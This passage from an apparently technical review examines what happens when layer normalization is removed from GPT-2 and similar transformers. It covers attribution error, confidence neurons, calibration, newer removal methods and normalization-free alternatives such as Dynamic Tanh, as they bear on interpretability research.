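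| GPT-2 small | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Without normalization | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct. The other two rows are more informative because they show how rough the approximation is for single heads in a normal model. The error had no consistent relation to the size of the effect, so these rows don't show that half of any particular head's attribution is wrong.

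Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve as well. This method estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for each component. It multiplies the gradient of the metric by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

estimated effect = ∇f · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Normalization should make this estimate less accurate, because the gradient is zero for any change that only lengthens the residual stream. In a test on 480 prompts like the "Mary" and "John" example, with the residual stream replaced before each block, the error did not shrink relative to the control. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

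They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the model, such as attention and the MLP layers, limit the method. That is plausible, but replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and a gradient would predict its effect poorly in almost any nonlinear model. Normalization might account for more of the error in smaller changes, such as patching one head.

### Confidence and calibration

Removing normalization also disables the neurons that adjust the model's confidence by changing the normalization scale. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest such neurons with their averages lowered the entropy of the output by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without normalization, the same replacement had no measurable effect on either. Fine-tuning alone also weakened these neurons in the control model, which kept normalization,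 and Baroni and colleagues could not fully explain why.

The average entropy of GPT-2 medium's output fell from 2.86 with normalization to 2.53 without it, so the model became more confident. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, nearly doubled to 0.034, assuming the original error was 0.019. The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a typo because the interval it gives is 0.018 to 0.020.

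Losing these neurons cannot easily explain the whole change in GPT-2 medium, because entropy fell by about 12 percent, while disabling the three strongest neurons in the original model lowered it by only about 3 percent. In GPT-2 small, disabling the top three neurons in the control reproduced the entropy of the model without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues take this as a sign that overconfidence has other causes. The result seems to fit a narrower conclusion, that losing the neurons could account for the lower entropy in that model but not for its worse predictions.

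Some of the change may also come from fine-tuning, because the comparison for GPT-2 medium is with the original model, not the fine-tuned control. For GPT-2 XL, the paper reports an entropy of 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without normalization. Fine-tuning alone therefore made GPT-2 XL more confident than fine-tuning and removing normalization did. Its calibration error was 0.022 in both the original and the control, and 0.025 without normalization. In a forum post, Baroni and colleagues say that the confidence neurons are about ten times weaker in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small, and that they raise confidence instead of lowering it.

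### Does normalization play a substantial role?

The small increases in loss support the claim that a model about as good as GPT-2 can work without layer normalization. They don't show that the original GPT-2 makes little use of it. Freezing every scale at once destroys the original model, and only retraining produces a version that works with frozen scales. The abstract of the 2025 paper draws a stronger conclusion from the losses than they support, that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling".

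The retraining also changes the model internally. In GPT-2 medium with normalization, the stream at the first token reaches a length of about 3,600. Without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500, as it does at other tokens. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention falls from 55.3 to 45.3 percent.

The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that normalization is not essential for comparable performance "in these models". This narrower claim is better supported, because the average loss can hide effects of normalization that appear only on rare inputs, such as the three Pile sequences, or effects on calibration, which change the loss only slightly.

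Normalization may also matter more in models that apply the same block repeatedly, which Buehlmaier (2026) studies in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*. Unlike a constant divisor, layer normalization makes the block less sensitive as its activations grow, which helps small disturbances die out over many repetitions.

### Why the last normalization is different

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found a simpler way to remove normalization. They mix each normalization's output with that of a fixed linear map and gradually lower the share of the former from 1 to 0, in all the chosen layers together. For RMSNorm, with a gate γ that falls from 1 to 0, the output is

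γ · RMSNorm(x)ᵢ + (1 − γ) · c g̃ᵢ xᵢ

The constant c makes the two parts as similar as possible when the change begins, and the gains g̃ᵢ continue to learn.

The final normalization also prevents training from reducing the loss by lengthening the last residual stream, because it makes the logits independent of the stream's length. Without it, a longer stream means larger logits, which always lower the loss if the correct token already ranks first. For example, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 when the first logit belongs to the correct token. In small models trained on children's stories, removing the final normalization made the logits grow rapidly.

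To stop this growth, Kanavalau and colleagues penalize the squared difference between each token's scale and a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss instead compares each scale with the batch's current average, so it keeps the scales similar but lets them all grow together. This might help explain why their models are overconfident, though Kanavalau and colleagues do not report calibration.

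The new method gave losses similar to the earlier method's on most GPT-2 sizes and datasets. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 with all normalization removed and 2.53 with only the final normalization kept, so removal does not have to cause a failure like the earlier loss of 130.22. But removing the internal normalizations of GPT-2 large raised its loss on the same data from 2.62 to 2.79, which suggests that removal can still worsen performance on unfamiliar text.

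Kanavalau and colleagues recommend keeping the final normalization because it makes training more stable. Unfortunately for interpretability, it also makes direct logit attribution inexact. Removing only the internal normalizations would still help trace effects between layers, where attribution graphs now have to freeze their scales.

### How far has removal been extended?

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes all 25 normalizations from a model of about GPT-2's size that uses sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax. This is meant to let software check explanations of the model's circuits with exact arithmetic. After fine-tuning on about 1.3 billion tokens, the loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087. Low-precision rounding in the comparison at first made it seem that merging the constant scales into the weights changed the model's outputs considerably.

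These results do not cover the models most people use now. Kanavalau and colleagues removed RMSNorm, the usual form of normalization in current language models, but only from models with up to 30 million parameters. Baroni and colleagues started adapting their method to Pythia but ran out of time, and their conference slides still list models beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. Encouragingly, the amount of fine-tuning data grew more slowly than the number of parameters, but the larger models also needed more tuning of the settings and were more likely to fail during training.

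### Functions that treat each coordinate separately

Another option is to train a model from the start with something other than normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues propose Dynamic Tanh in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025). It replaces every normalization layer, including the final one, with

DyT(x)ᵢ = gᵢ tanh(α xᵢ) + bᵢ

where α is a learned number. The tanh function is roughly linear near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it limits extreme values much as normalization does. Each output depends only on its own input, so there is no output coupling. In the earlier example with the stream (3, 4), removing the component that wrote (3, 0) would no longer affect a token that depends only on the second coordinate.

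Contributions still don't sum to the output, because several components usually write to the same coordinate. If two components each write 1 and α is 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96. Removing either lowers it only to tanh(1) = 0.76, so their direct effects sum to 0.40 instead of 0.96. Saturation can hide the effects of two features on a probability in the same way. A component can also weaken another's effect by pushing a shared coordinate into the flat part of the curve. Baroni and colleagues therefore prefer a linear replacement for interpretability.

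Later work has looked for better functions of this kind. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) decouples the coordinates of layer normalization to derive a function which handles extreme values more like layer normalization than Dynamic Tanh does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces Derf, which replaces tanh with the S-shaped error function and outperforms layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on tasks including images, speech and DNA. Both functions are still nonlinear.

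In work on language models, *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dynamic Tanh is fragile in deep networks. It proposes limiting the input to tanh using statistics computed from the data. Each block computes these statistics twice, once exactly and once approximately. Training is stable and slightly faster than with RMSNorm, but the shared statistics bring back a form of the coupling that Dynamic Tanh removed.

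### From the altered model back to the original

Researchers have mostly not tested whether findings from an altered model apply to the original. Heimersheim says this is unknown for GPT-2 without normalization, but hopes the findings will transfer because some other interpretability results have carried over between versions of a model. There is some evidence that the versions are similar, since activation patching gave much the same pattern in the original GPT-2 small, the control and the version without normalization. The same neurons also have the large weights and even effect on logits that identify confidence neurons.

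The confidence neurons kept their distinctive weights in the altered model but lost their function, so someone who studied only that model would wrongly conclude that they do nothing in the original. A better check would be to find a circuit in the altered model and use it to predict the effects of disabling parts of the original. One could then compare its prediction errors with those of a circuit found in the original using frozen scales.

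Researchers can find each component's exact direct effect on the logits in the original model by recomputing the final scale, which takes little computation. They need the altered model only if they want contributions that add up to the logit and also predict what happens when several components are removed together.

If people use the altered model itself, its explanations don't need to transfer to the original. This is realistic for sigmoid heads, which take little compute to train and reduce accuracy only slightly. It is less likely for language models without normalization, as Heimersheim does not expect companies to accept their higher loss. Faster generation could change that. Kanavalau and colleagues generated text up to 18 percent faster after removing the internal normalizations, but they measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters.
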